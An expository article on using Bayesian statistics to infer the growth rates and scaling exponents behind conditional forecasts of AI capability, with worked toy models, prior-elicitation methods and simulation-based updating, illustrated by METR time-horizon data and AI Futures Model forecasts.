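# Inferring AI scaling-law parameters from conditional capability forecasts

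## The parameters and the forecasts

A conditional capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do if some other event happens first, such as a benchmark result or a measured speed-up in research. Any such forecast depends on a belief about how fast capability grows, which can usually be described by a few continuous parameters, such as a doubling time or an exponent. Inferring those parameters from the forecast is a problem in Bayesian statistics, and it does not always have a single answer.

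A good example comes from November 2026, just after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the increase to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used the AI Futures Model, their simulation of AI progress, to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive if the factor really was 1.7 in November 2026. This milestone is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The model's median forecast was February 2027.

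That is three months away. What growth rate must someone believe in to expect it?

An early date can come from a steep curve or a high starting point, and the date alone does not show which. A simpler extrapolation in the same post gives July or September 2027, and Lifland and colleagues attribute the difference from the full model's date to two causes. The full model includes the further speed-up from automation, which makes its curve steeper. The simulated histories that reach 1.7 also tend to start higher, with AIs that already had better research judgement in September.

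### From loss curves to capability trends

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. The standard example concerns loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the removable loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws of this kind to language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refitted them in 2022 with E as an explicit term. If α were 0.15, ten times the compute would cut the removable loss by 29%, and halving it would take about a hundred times the compute.

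People usually want forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, rather than of their loss. One widely used measure of this is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unattended, and that it covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

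Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the exact definition. Let p(t) be the probability that a given AI solves a task that takes a human t minutes. The horizon at success rate q is the t for which p(t) = q. METR estimates p(t) with a logistic curve:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = c − s·log2(t)

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon satisfies log2(t) = c/s. At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon satisfies log2(t) = (c − 1.39)/s. If every AI has the same slope s, as in Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, the two horizons always differ by the same factor and so double at the same rate. A forecast about either one is then a forecast about the same growth rate. METR's headline method lets s vary between AIs, but the two trends are still very similar.

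METR published its latest evaluations on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the result that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is a tenfold increase.

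The doubling time is the more robust of those two figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds 1.2 to every value of log2(horizon) without changing the slope. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and the analysis did not test for this bias.

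A trend of this kind runs over calendar time, but L(C) has no time variable. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, links the two. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, effective compute triples without any new chips. Developers can count the operations but have to estimate the algorithmic gain, so any current figure for effective compute includes the error in that estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated faster algorithmic gains than earlier work had, though the results were broadly consistent.

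Write H for the horizon and F for effective compute, and suppose that

log2(H) = a + b·log2(F)

This is a scaling law with exponent b. It implies that the number of horizon doublings per year equals b times the number of doublings of F per year, so the calendar trend alone does not reveal either factor. For example, the 3.3 doublings a year above imply a b of about 1 if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but about 0.68 if it grows thirtyfold. The two cases produce the same trend until the growth of F changes. If a chip shortage divided F's yearly growth factor by four, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about nine in the first case and about six in the second.

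Forecasts that extrapolate the horizon chart therefore depend on both b and the growth of F, neither of which appears in the chart. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is purely an empirical pattern, and people dispute whether it is exponential.

The third measure in common use is the composite capability index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best known. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. Each model m gets a capability K and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope s, and the predicted score is

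score = σ(s_b·(K_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The public index uses a different numbering. On it, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1; Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, so a gap of a point or two means little. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

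The units of a capability index are arbitrary, which makes growth parameters estimated from it hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues note that stretching or shifting the whole scale fits the data equally well, so they fix the scale by setting one benchmark, WinoGrande, to difficulty zero and slope one. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the problem may go deeper because benchmark data may be only ordinal, able to rank models but not to measure how much better one is than another. If so, any transformation of the scale that preserves the ranking is equally valid, and progress that is linear on one version can accelerate on another. Ho and colleagues' own conversion from index score K to time horizon shows how the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. They find that horizon ≈ exp(3.69·K − 4.58) fits well (R² of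 0.85), so a steady gain of 0.55 index units a year corresponds to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in hours, or a doubling about every four months.

Human working time has a meaning outside the statistics, but the kind of work still matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by the same models' index scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would lower the curve without changing its growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predict. The exact ratios are less certain because he converted the benchmark horizons from index scores instead of measuring them directly. This hardly affects the practical lesson that a doubling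 time applies to a particular set of tasks, so a forecast has to specify the tasks to make its growth rate clear.

The exponents α and b are scaling-law parameters. In a broader sense, the term also covers any continuous number that determines how capability grows with compute, research effort or time. Examples include the returns to research, which determine whether automated research speeds itself up, and doubling times.

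### What makes a forecast conditional

Call the outcome Y and the conditioning event X. A conditional forecast is P(Y|X), the probability of Y given that X happens, or, when Y is a quantity, its expected value or median given X. Three other things look similar.

One is the ordinary, unconditional forecast P(Y), which averages over X happening and not happening:

P(Y) = P(Y|X)·P(X) + P(Y|not X)·P(not X)

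When X is unlikely, P(Y) contains almost no information about P(Y|X). Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive August 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Model assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If two people both give X a 4% chance and disagree only about what would follow from it, with one putting P(Y|X) at 90% and the other at 30%, their forecasts of P(Y) differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Learning P(Y|X) therefore requires asking for it directly.

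A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for a causal claim. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y given that we learn X has happened, while the probability of Y if someone makes X happen is written P(Y|do(X)), after Judea Pearl. For example, a record score on a coding benchmark is evidence that AI is improving quickly, but a lab that reaches that score by training on the benchmark's own questions has not changed the rate of improvement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that a 20% forecast does not help an official judge whether a given action would change that probability. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how timelines change under different investment scenarios. Those are questions about do(X). If investors choose to double their spending, they have probably seen something encouraging,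 and a forecaster should update on that as well as on the spending itself. If a government orders the same spending, the forecaster can infer less from it.

Forecasters also revise their forecasts after an event has happened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such revision. In January the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The March forecast is not P(Y|X) with the 12-hour measurement as X, because Cotra had also seen AI agents write a browser and a C compiler, and had looked at which of the long tasks Opus 4.6 solved. A revision reflects everything the forecaster learned or reconsidered between the two dates, so it differs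 from a conditional forecast, which fixes one event in advance and holds the rest of the forecaster's knowledge constant.

Lifland and colleagues published both kinds of forecast in one post. The model's conditional median is February 2027. In their own forecasts, which also draw on other evidence, they say only that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down by much. The model's forecast is conditional on an event that is itself uncertain. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, the conditional forecast would not apply, though it could still be sound.

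### The identity that links them

Let θ stand for the unknown parameter, a doubling time for example. Before hearing about X, the forecaster has a prior, p(θ), which spreads probability over the possible values. The likelihood, P(X|θ), is the probability of the event for each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over θ once X is taken as true:

p(θ|X) = P(X|θ)·p(θ) / P(X)

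Each parameter value gains or loses weight according to how probable the event is under that value. The denominator P(X) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the new weights add up to one.

The forecast for Y is then an average over the posterior:

P(Y|X) = ∫ P(Y|θ,X)·p(θ|X) dθ

The probability of Y given X is an average over θ of the probability of Y given both θ and X, weighted by the probability of θ given X. The probability being averaged depends on X as well as θ because an event can be evidence about Y without being evidence about θ. For example, a high horizon reading in March raises the odds of a high reading in December for any doubling time, because the curve has less far to climb. The formula therefore captures the ambiguity in the February 2027 forecast between a steep curve and a high one.

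An example with invented numbers illustrates the identity. Suppose a forecaster thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or eight. X is a strong benchmark result next spring, with probability 0.6 if the doubling time is four months and 0.2 if it is eight. Given X, the probability that the doubling time is four months rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Y is a milestone at the end of the year, with probability 0.8 if the doubling time is four months and 0.1 if it is eight. If X is relevant to Y only through the doubling time, then P(Y|X) = 0.75·0.8 + 0.25·0.1 = 0.625. The unconditional forecast, P(Y), is 0.45.

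A forecaster can use that calculation to work out how an event should change their own parameters. A reader who hears someone else say "62.5% if X" can reverse it to infer what growth rate the speaker has in mind. Given the same 0.8 and 0.1, the speaker must put a weight of 75% on four months to get 0.625. That weight is equivalent to posterior odds of three to one, and dividing them by the likelihood ratio, also three to one, recovers the even prior.

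The backward reading worked because there were two candidate doubling times and one unknown weight, and it required the reader to know how the speaker gets from a doubling time to the milestone. Suppose there is a third candidate, six months, with a 0.4 chance of the milestone. Then 75% on four months and 25% on eight still gives 0.625, but so does 56% on four months and 44% on six, with nothing on eight. A speaker who takes slow growth seriously can therefore make the same forecast as one who has ruled it out.

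## What a conditional forecast implies about a growth rate

A growth rate can take any value, so inferring one from a real forecast means considering infinitely many candidates. Assuming a shape for the forecaster's prior makes the problem manageable by leaving only a few unknown numbers. The easiest case to solve exactly is a normal prior with normal noise.

### From a growth rate to a forecast

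Suppose the time horizon doubles g times in an average year, and a forecaster's prior for g is N(3, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. The mean corresponds to a doubling time of four months. She puts about two thirds of her probability between 2 and 4 doublings a year, which correspond to doubling times of six and three months. Each year's observed gain, d, is g plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise is independent from year to year and represents everything that does not carry over, such as the timing of releases.

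Once she has seen this year's gain, her forecast for next year is her posterior mean for g, because next year's noise averages zero. With normal distributions, that mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation. The weights are precisions, meaning one divided by the variance. Her prior has precision 1, and a year's observation has precision 1/0.25 = 4, so

E[next year's gain | d] = (1·3 + 4·d) / (1 + 4) = 3 + 0.8·(d − 3)

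After a year with 4 doublings she expects 3.8 more, and after a year with 2 she expects 2.2.

Her uncertainty shrinks too. The posterior variance of g is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Next year's gain has its own noise, so the variance of her forecast is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. Before she saw anything, it was 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The slope of 0.8 is the share of that original variance that came from uncertainty about g, 1/1.25. Write τ² for the prior variance of g and σ² for the noise variance. Then the slope is

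k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A forecaster's k is 0 if they think years differ only by luck and so ignore this year's result, and 1 if they think there is no luck and so expect this year's gain to repeat exactly.

### From a forecast to a growth rate

Suppose a reader knows the form of a forecaster's model but not its parameters. The forecaster says she expects 3 doublings in a typical year, but after a year with 4, she would expect 3.8 the next year. The slope is then (3.8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 0.8, so τ² must be four times σ². The slope determines only the ratio of the variances, since variances of 4 and 1 would give the same slope as 1 and 0.25.

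The spread of her conditional forecast supplies the size. Its variance V is the posterior variance of g, which works out to k·σ², plus the noise variance σ²:

V = σ²·(1 + k)

If V is 0.45, then σ² = 0.45/1.8 = 0.25, and τ² = 0.25·0.8/0.2 = 1. The reader has recovered the whole prior.

Few people can state a variance. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, summarize the usual advice to ask for medians and other quantiles instead. Here the reader could ask the forecaster what gain she thinks next year has a one-in-four chance of exceeding if this year's gain is 4. She would say 4.25, which is 0.45 above her median. The upper quartile of a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so her standard deviation is 0.45/0.674, or 0.67, and its square is the required variance of 0.45.

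The recovery is fragile, however. The table keeps her conditional variance at 0.45 and changes only the gain she expects after a year with a gain of 4.

| Expected gain | Slope k | Noise variance σ² | Prior variance τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 2.13 |

Changing the forecast from 3.8 to 3.9, which most people would treat as rounding, more than doubles the inferred prior variance. A more extreme supposition makes the inference less sensitive to such small errors. After a year with 5 doublings she should expect 4.6, and an error of 0.1 in that answer moves the prior variance only to 0.77 or 1.38. But the supposition can be too extreme. Drawing on earlier work, Elfadaly and Garthwaite advise in *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models* that hypothetical data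 should differ enough from the expert's beliefs to change them measurably, but not so much that she dismisses the data as false.

### Why the ordinary forecast is not enough

Her unconditional forecast for one year, N(3, 1.25), contains much less information because it gives only the sum of the two variances. Someone with a prior variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1 would publish the same forecast. But after a year with 4 doublings, that person would expect 3.2 more, whereas she would expect 3.8.

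Statisticians have met this problem repeatedly. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) includes a worked example in which the prior and noise variances likewise enter the predictions only as sums. In *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, Manderson and Goudie (2023) find that very different priors often produce practically indistinguishable predictions. When noise simply adds to the outcome, they advise setting the prior for its variance from knowledge of the measurement process. Where several priors still fit equally well, they choose the one with the largest spread. This convention is sensible, but it reflects the analyst's caution and doesn't show what the forecaster believes.

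A conditional question can separate g from noise because g carries over to the next year but noise does not. Asking the forecaster for the typical gap between this year's gain and next year's also works, because g cancels out and only noise remains. In the toy model, the median gap is 0.48 doublings, and a reader can calculate σ² directly from that.

### What one conditional forecast leaves open

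All this assumed that the reader knew her unconditional mean. If she says only "after 4 doublings I expect 3.8 more", and her unconditional mean is m, the reader has one equation:

m + k·(4 − m) = 3.8

The same conditional forecast is consistent with a mean of 3 and a slope of 0.8, a mean of 2 and a slope of 0.9, or a mean of 3.6 and a slope of 0.5. Published conditional forecasts often give only one number for one event. The February 2027 median for a superhuman AI researcher is an example, although the AI Futures Model behind it has many more than two unknowns.

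A single conditional forecast also doesn't determine the shape of the prior, because forecasters with quite different beliefs about how fast progress could be can agree on it. A forecaster might think g is either 2.2 or 3.8, with equal probability. A year with 4 doublings makes 3.8 about 600 times as likely as 2.2, so this forecaster expects 3.8 more doublings, the same number the toy model gives. After a year with 5 doublings, this forecaster would still expect 3.8 more, while the toy model gives 4.6.

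If the noise is normal with known variance σ², her answers for every possible d would determine the shape of her prior. Tweedie's formula states that the forecast minus d, divided by σ², equals the slope of the logarithm of her probability density for d. At 4 doublings this is (3.8 − 4)/0.25 = −0.8, which matches the slope for N(3, 1.25). Her full set of answers therefore determines the density, and removing the noise from it recovers the prior. The answers fall on a straight line only if the prior is normal. Nobody will answer infinitely many questions, but a second question, at 5 doublings, is enough to distinguish the two forecasters above.

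The assumption of independent noise is harder to check. Suppose a second forecaster is certain that g is 3 but thinks that 80% of any surprise persists into the following year. If a year's gain has variance 1.25, this forecaster also expects 3.8 doublings after a year with 4, with the same conditional variance of 0.45. These beliefs about any two consecutive years match the toy model exactly, so no question about two consecutive years can distinguish the two forecasters, but a question about a later year can. Five years after the year with 4 doublings, the toy forecaster still expects 3.8 a year, while the second forecaster expects 3.3.

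If the forecaster expects more than 4 doublings after a year with 4, her slope is above 1, which no pair of variances in the toy model can produce. She presumably thinks growth is accelerating, so a reader who assumes a constant g will misinterpret her forecast.

### Splitting the trend into compute and an exponent

Even a perfectly recovered growth rate g may be the wrong parameter, because under a scaling law g is the exponent b times the number of doublings of effective compute per year. An exponent of 1 with three doublings a year therefore gives the same trend forecasts as an exponent of 0.5 with six.

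The extra question has to suppose a different rate of compute growth. For example, it could ask how many times the horizon would double next year if a chip shortage held effective compute to two doublings. The forecaster with an exponent of 1 will say two, and the one with an exponent of 0.5 will say one. The question should name the cause of the slowdown, because a slowdown caused by investors' disappointment with the models would itself be evidence about b.

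Two forecasters can also agree on both averages but disagree about which one is uncertain. Suppose both expect an exponent of 1 and three doublings of compute. One is sure about compute, so if capability doubles 4 times in a year, she infers a higher exponent, about 1.27. The other is sure about the exponent, so he infers that compute is growing faster. Both now expect 3.8 doublings of capability. If the chip shortage followed such a year, she would expect about 2.5 and he would expect 2. Their answers differ here because the question includes both the strong year and the shortage. Both would say 2 if asked about the shortage alone.

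### Two conditional probabilities and a beta prior

Many forecasts concern events that either happen or do not, such as whether a lab's next flagship model lands above the trend line. Let θ be the chance that any given release does so, and treat releases as independent once θ is known. The standard prior for such a chance is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. The forecaster's conditional probabilities for the next release are therefore

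p = P(success | one success) = (α + 1) / (α + β + 1)

q = P(success | one failure) = α / (α + β + 1)

Their difference is 1/(α + β + 1), which gives

α = q / (p − q) and β = (1 − p) / (p − q)

If she says 60% after a success and 40% after a failure, both parameters equal 2. Two conditional probabilities are enough because θ itself determines how much the outcomes vary by chance, so there is no separate noise variance to find.

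*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) uses this same prior as an example. Someone who holds it expects zero, one or two successes in the next two trials with probabilities of 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10. The average of the three possible posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, is the original prior. Conditional forecasts must likewise average to the unconditional one, which here has to be 50%. If she says 60% and 40% but puts the unconditional chance at 70%, no prior fits all three answers.

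*Synthetic Priors* (2026) explains that a beta prior is equivalent to α + β imaginary trials, of which α succeeded. Someone who thinks that about 10% of patients respond to a placebo, and is as confident as ten observations would justify, sets α to 1 and β to 9. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) extends the idea to other models by measuring a prior in units of data. By that measure, the toy prior on g is equivalent to σ²/τ², or a quarter, of one year's observation, which is why a single year moves the forecast so far.

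### Asking people about imaginary evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1950 that every prior should be interpretable as the result of a hypothetical past experiment. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes how he also reversed the usual calculation, asking which prior, combined with given data, would lead to a specified posterior. For example, suppose each of a series of imagined results is ten times more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who would need four of them to reach even odds must have started at 10,000 to one against the hypothesis.

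Robert Winkler turned this into a practical interview method in 1967, when he compared four ways of obtaining a beta prior. In one of them, called hypothetical future samples, the interviewer asks someone to estimate the success rate, then asks what her estimate would be if she had seen a particular sample. If she starts at 50% and would move to 70% after 8 successes in 10 trials, her prior carries as much weight as five trials.

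In 1980 Joseph Kadane and colleagues extended the approach to linear regression, in which an outcome depends on several known inputs. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) describes how it works. The expert gives a median and several upper quantiles for the outcome at chosen values of the inputs. The interviewer then presents hypothetical results in stages, asking for a new median and upper quartile after each addition. For a capability trend, the input would be time or the logarithm of compute, the outcome would be the logarithm of the horizon, and the regression coefficient would be the growth rate.

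Analysts have reason to ask experts about outcomes because experts know more about outcomes than about parameters. Many people who follow AI have a view on what next year's models will do, but few have one on b. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues) calls this approach predictive elicitation, and calls asking about the parameters directly structural elicitation. Predictive elicitation requires a slower, more complex interview, which the analyst has to adapt to each problem.

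Garthwaite and Dickey's method, written for industrial chemists, also covers a forecaster who is unsure how large the noise is. Their program has the chemist estimate the typical difference between two experiments run under identical conditions. The chemist then supposes that the difference was only half as large, and estimates the difference in a further pair. The larger the revision, the less confident the chemist was in the original estimate.

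This relies on a single revision, so Elfadaly and Garthwaite added more. Their program shows up to 16 hypothetical differences in five growing sets, calculates the confidence parameter from each answer, gives the expert a chance to revise, and then takes the geometric mean. The toy model allows a similar check. After one year with 4 doublings, the forecaster should expect 3.8, after two such years 3.89, and after four 3.94. If her answers imply different priors, she has either made a mistake or does not hold the model's assumptions.

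Recent methods do most of the algebra by computer. Hartmann and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into ranges, ask for the probability of each, and search for the prior whose predictions match best. *PriorWeaver* (2025) has analysts build whole imaginary datasets, derives a prior from them, and shows the analysts what it predicts so they can correct it. *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) asks which hypothetical results would be surprising and keeps the priors that agree with those judgements. Such judgements help only if they concern the right quantity. For example, judging that a year with 7 doublings would be astonishing limits the total variance of 1.25 but doesn't determine how much of it comes from g and how much from noise.

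Bockting and colleagues offer a way to check, before interviewing anyone, whether the questions can identify the prior. The analyst picks a known prior, calculates how a person who held it would answer, and feeds those answers to the method. If the method reproduces the answers but returns a different prior, the algorithm may be working and the questions may be too few or badly chosen. They also suggest changing one feature of the prior at a time to see which answers change. In the toy model, shifting variance from noise to g while holding the total at 1.25 leaves the one-year forecast the same but changes the conditional forecast a great deal. The Python package *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) can be used for such tests and handles questions about both parameters and outcomes.

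### How well people answer

Most of the tests use simulated experts, who make only the errors the programmer gives them. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* (1988) simulated errors in the answers used to build a beta prior, and questions about imaginary results appeared less sensitive to those errors than an older method based on the mode. Hartmann and colleagues simulated a regression with yes-or-no outcomes and recovered priors on up to five or six parameters, but they needed probabilities at roughly 15 settings of the inputs. Surveys of AI forecasters rarely ask anyone for that many conditional probabilities about one quantity.

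The same paper reports a small study in which five doctoral students in computer science gave probabilities for the heights of boys and men at four ages, and also answered direct questions about the parameters of a human growth curve. All five were more comfortable with the height questions and more confident in the resulting prior. The detailed results for one student are more mixed. The student's answers about height implied an adult height of 174.5 cm, against 174.6 cm in a fit to real data. They also matched the reference value of 0.1 for one of the curve's two rate constants, for which the student's direct answer was 1.2. For the other constant they implied 3.3, while the direct answer matched the reference value of 1.2. The student therefore predicted height well, but the same predictions implied a growth parameter that was wrong by a factor of almost three.

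People asked about hypothetical data tend to revise their opinions too little, a bias psychologists call conservatism. Garthwaite and Dickey cite experiments that found this bias, and they kept hypothetical data to a minimum because of it. In the toy model, if the forecaster's beliefs imply 3.8 but she answers 3.5, the first row of the table applies, and the reader infers a prior variance of 0.30 instead of 1. She would appear to have firm views about the growth rate when she had only underestimated how far the evidence would move her.

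Experts can also be overconfident. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. If the distributions are normal, intervals that narrow imply standard deviations about half as large as they should be. The same error in the conditional forecast would roughly halve the recovered standard deviations of both g and the noise but leave the slope at 0.8. Overconfidence is not universal, though. Garthwaite and Dickey mention weather forecasters whose 50% intervals were well calibrated, and an experiment on simple regression in which people's intervals were too wide.

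A more basic objection is that people do not have the stable probabilities that these calculations assume. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024) accept much of this in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, writing that most people cannot express what they know as probabilities but will do so if asked, sometimes after very superficial thought. The usual remedy is to ask more questions than there are unknowns, to expose contradictions. For example, suppose the forecaster's answers give an unconditional variance of 1.25 and a slope of 0.8, but she puts the upper quartile after a year with 4 doublings at 4.4. That quartile implies a conditional variance of 0.79 and, given the unconditional variance of 1.25, a slope of 0.61. The prior variance of g is then either 1 or about 0.76, depending on which answers the reader trusts.

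Mikkola and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts. An analyst can fit the prior that comes closest to all the answers, or treat each answer as a noisy report and infer the prior from them. The second seems better for growth rates because it carries the uncertainty through to τ², where small errors matter most. The analyst can also show the expert the contradiction and let her fix it. This can uncover a misunderstanding, but a program that accepts only coherent answers may create consistency that was not there before.

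In their 2005 review, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan call an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. A reader who recovers N(3, 1) from a set of conditional forecasts has therefore learned what the forecaster believes about g, but would need measurements to check whether the horizon doubles about three times a year.

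## Computing the updated parameters

The toy model has a formula for its update because all its distributions are normal. Simulations such as the AI Futures Model have many parameters and feed each month's progress into the next, so nobody can write a formula for the probability of an event given the parameters. An analyst can still run such a simulation many times and see which runs fit the new information. The toy model is useful for checking methods based on such runs because it has an exact answer. With a prior of N(3, 1) for g, the growth rate in doublings a year, and an observed gain of 4, the updated mean of g is 3.8.

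### Filtering simulated histories

The simplest method is filtering, which statisticians call rejection sampling:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the prior.
2. Run the model once with those parameters, including its random noise.
3. Keep the parameters if the run matches the event, and discard them otherwise.
4. Repeat many times, and treat the surviving parameters as a sample from the posterior.

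This works because the share of surviving samples with a given parameter value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the event under that value, which is Bayes' rule. The analyst must trust the prior and the model but doesn't need to calculate a likelihood.

Step 3 is straightforward for an event such as a gain above 4. A gain of exactly 4 is a problem because a continuous simulated gain has probability zero of equaling 4, as *Learning Summary Statistic for Approximate Bayesian Computation via Deep Neural Network* (2015) points out. The usual solution is to keep every run that comes close enough, which makes the method a form of approximate Bayesian computation. In the toy model, keeping gains within 0.25 of 4 retains about 12% of the runs. The table shows the results for other bands with 1,000 runs. The third column is the average g that unlimited runs would give,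 and the last is the typical chance error with 1,000 runs.

| Band around 4 | Runs kept | Expected g | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 463 | 3.61 | 0.03 |
| ±0.5 | 238 | 3.75 | 0.03 |
| ±0.25 | 119 | 3.79 | 0.04 |
| ±0.05 | 24 | 3.80 | 0.09 |

The widest band gives too low an answer because gains just above 3 are more common in the prior than gains just below 5. The narrowest band removes that bias but leaves so few runs that random error is larger than the bias was at ±0.25. *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) similarly concludes that, for large datasets, once the band is narrow enough, narrowing it further may not improve accuracy, while the computation required rises steeply.

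Wilkinson (2008) proved in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* that filtering with a hard cut-off gives the correct posterior if the error between the report and the model's output is equally likely to fall anywhere within the band. For example, if someone publishes gains rounded to the nearest half, a reported 4 means anything from 3.75 to 4.25, and 3.79 is the exact answer.

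Filtering usually fails because too few runs survive, either because the event was unlikely or because the analyst is matching several things at once. If the gains in two successive years must both be within 0.25 of 4, only about 3% of runs survive. Requiring only that their average be within 0.25 of 4 brings the share back to 12%. In the toy model this loses no information about g, because the average contains all the information about g in the two gains. In a complicated simulation the analyst can't tell which summary has that property, and Wilkinson warns that an inadequate one adds an error of unknown size.

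### Weighting by a noisy report

Most published measurements have errors that tail off gradually, so a hard cut-off fits them badly. Importance weighting keeps every run and lets some count for more than others:

1. Draw parameters and run the model, as before.
2. For each run, calculate how probable the report would be if that run were the truth.
3. Divide these likelihoods by their sum, so that the weights add up to one.
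4. Replace every average over runs with a weighted average.

Suppose a report gives this year's gain as 4, with a reporting error whose standard deviation is 1. The report differs from g because of the year's luck, with variance 0.25, and the reporting error, with variance 1. The total is 1.25, so the report has a precision of 0.8, against 1 for the prior:

E[g | report of 4] = (1·3 + 0.8·4) / (1 + 0.8) = 3.44

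An exact observation would give 3.8. Weighted averages over simulated runs also converge on 3.44, but this method requires a distribution for the reporting error, which the analyst has to guess if the report doesn't state an error.

Unequal weights waste some of the runs. The standard measure of how many are left is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of run i. If all N weights are equal, the ESS is N, and if one run has all the weight, it is 1. In the noisy-report example, 1,000 runs are worth about 710. They are worth about 780 if the analyst draws only g and averages over the year's luck with a formula. Even for an exact gain of 4, this second version leaves an ESS of about 420, against 119 survivors from the ±0.25 filter.

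A surprising observation is much harder to handle. If the gain is exactly 7, the expected g should be 6.2, but fewer than one in 1,000 draws from the prior are that high, so the ESS falls to about 2. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of draws required is roughly exp(D), where D is the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior, or the posterior average of the log ratio of posterior to prior density. This gives about 2 draws for a gain of 4 and 250 for a gain of 7. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and a usable estimate needs several times as many draws.

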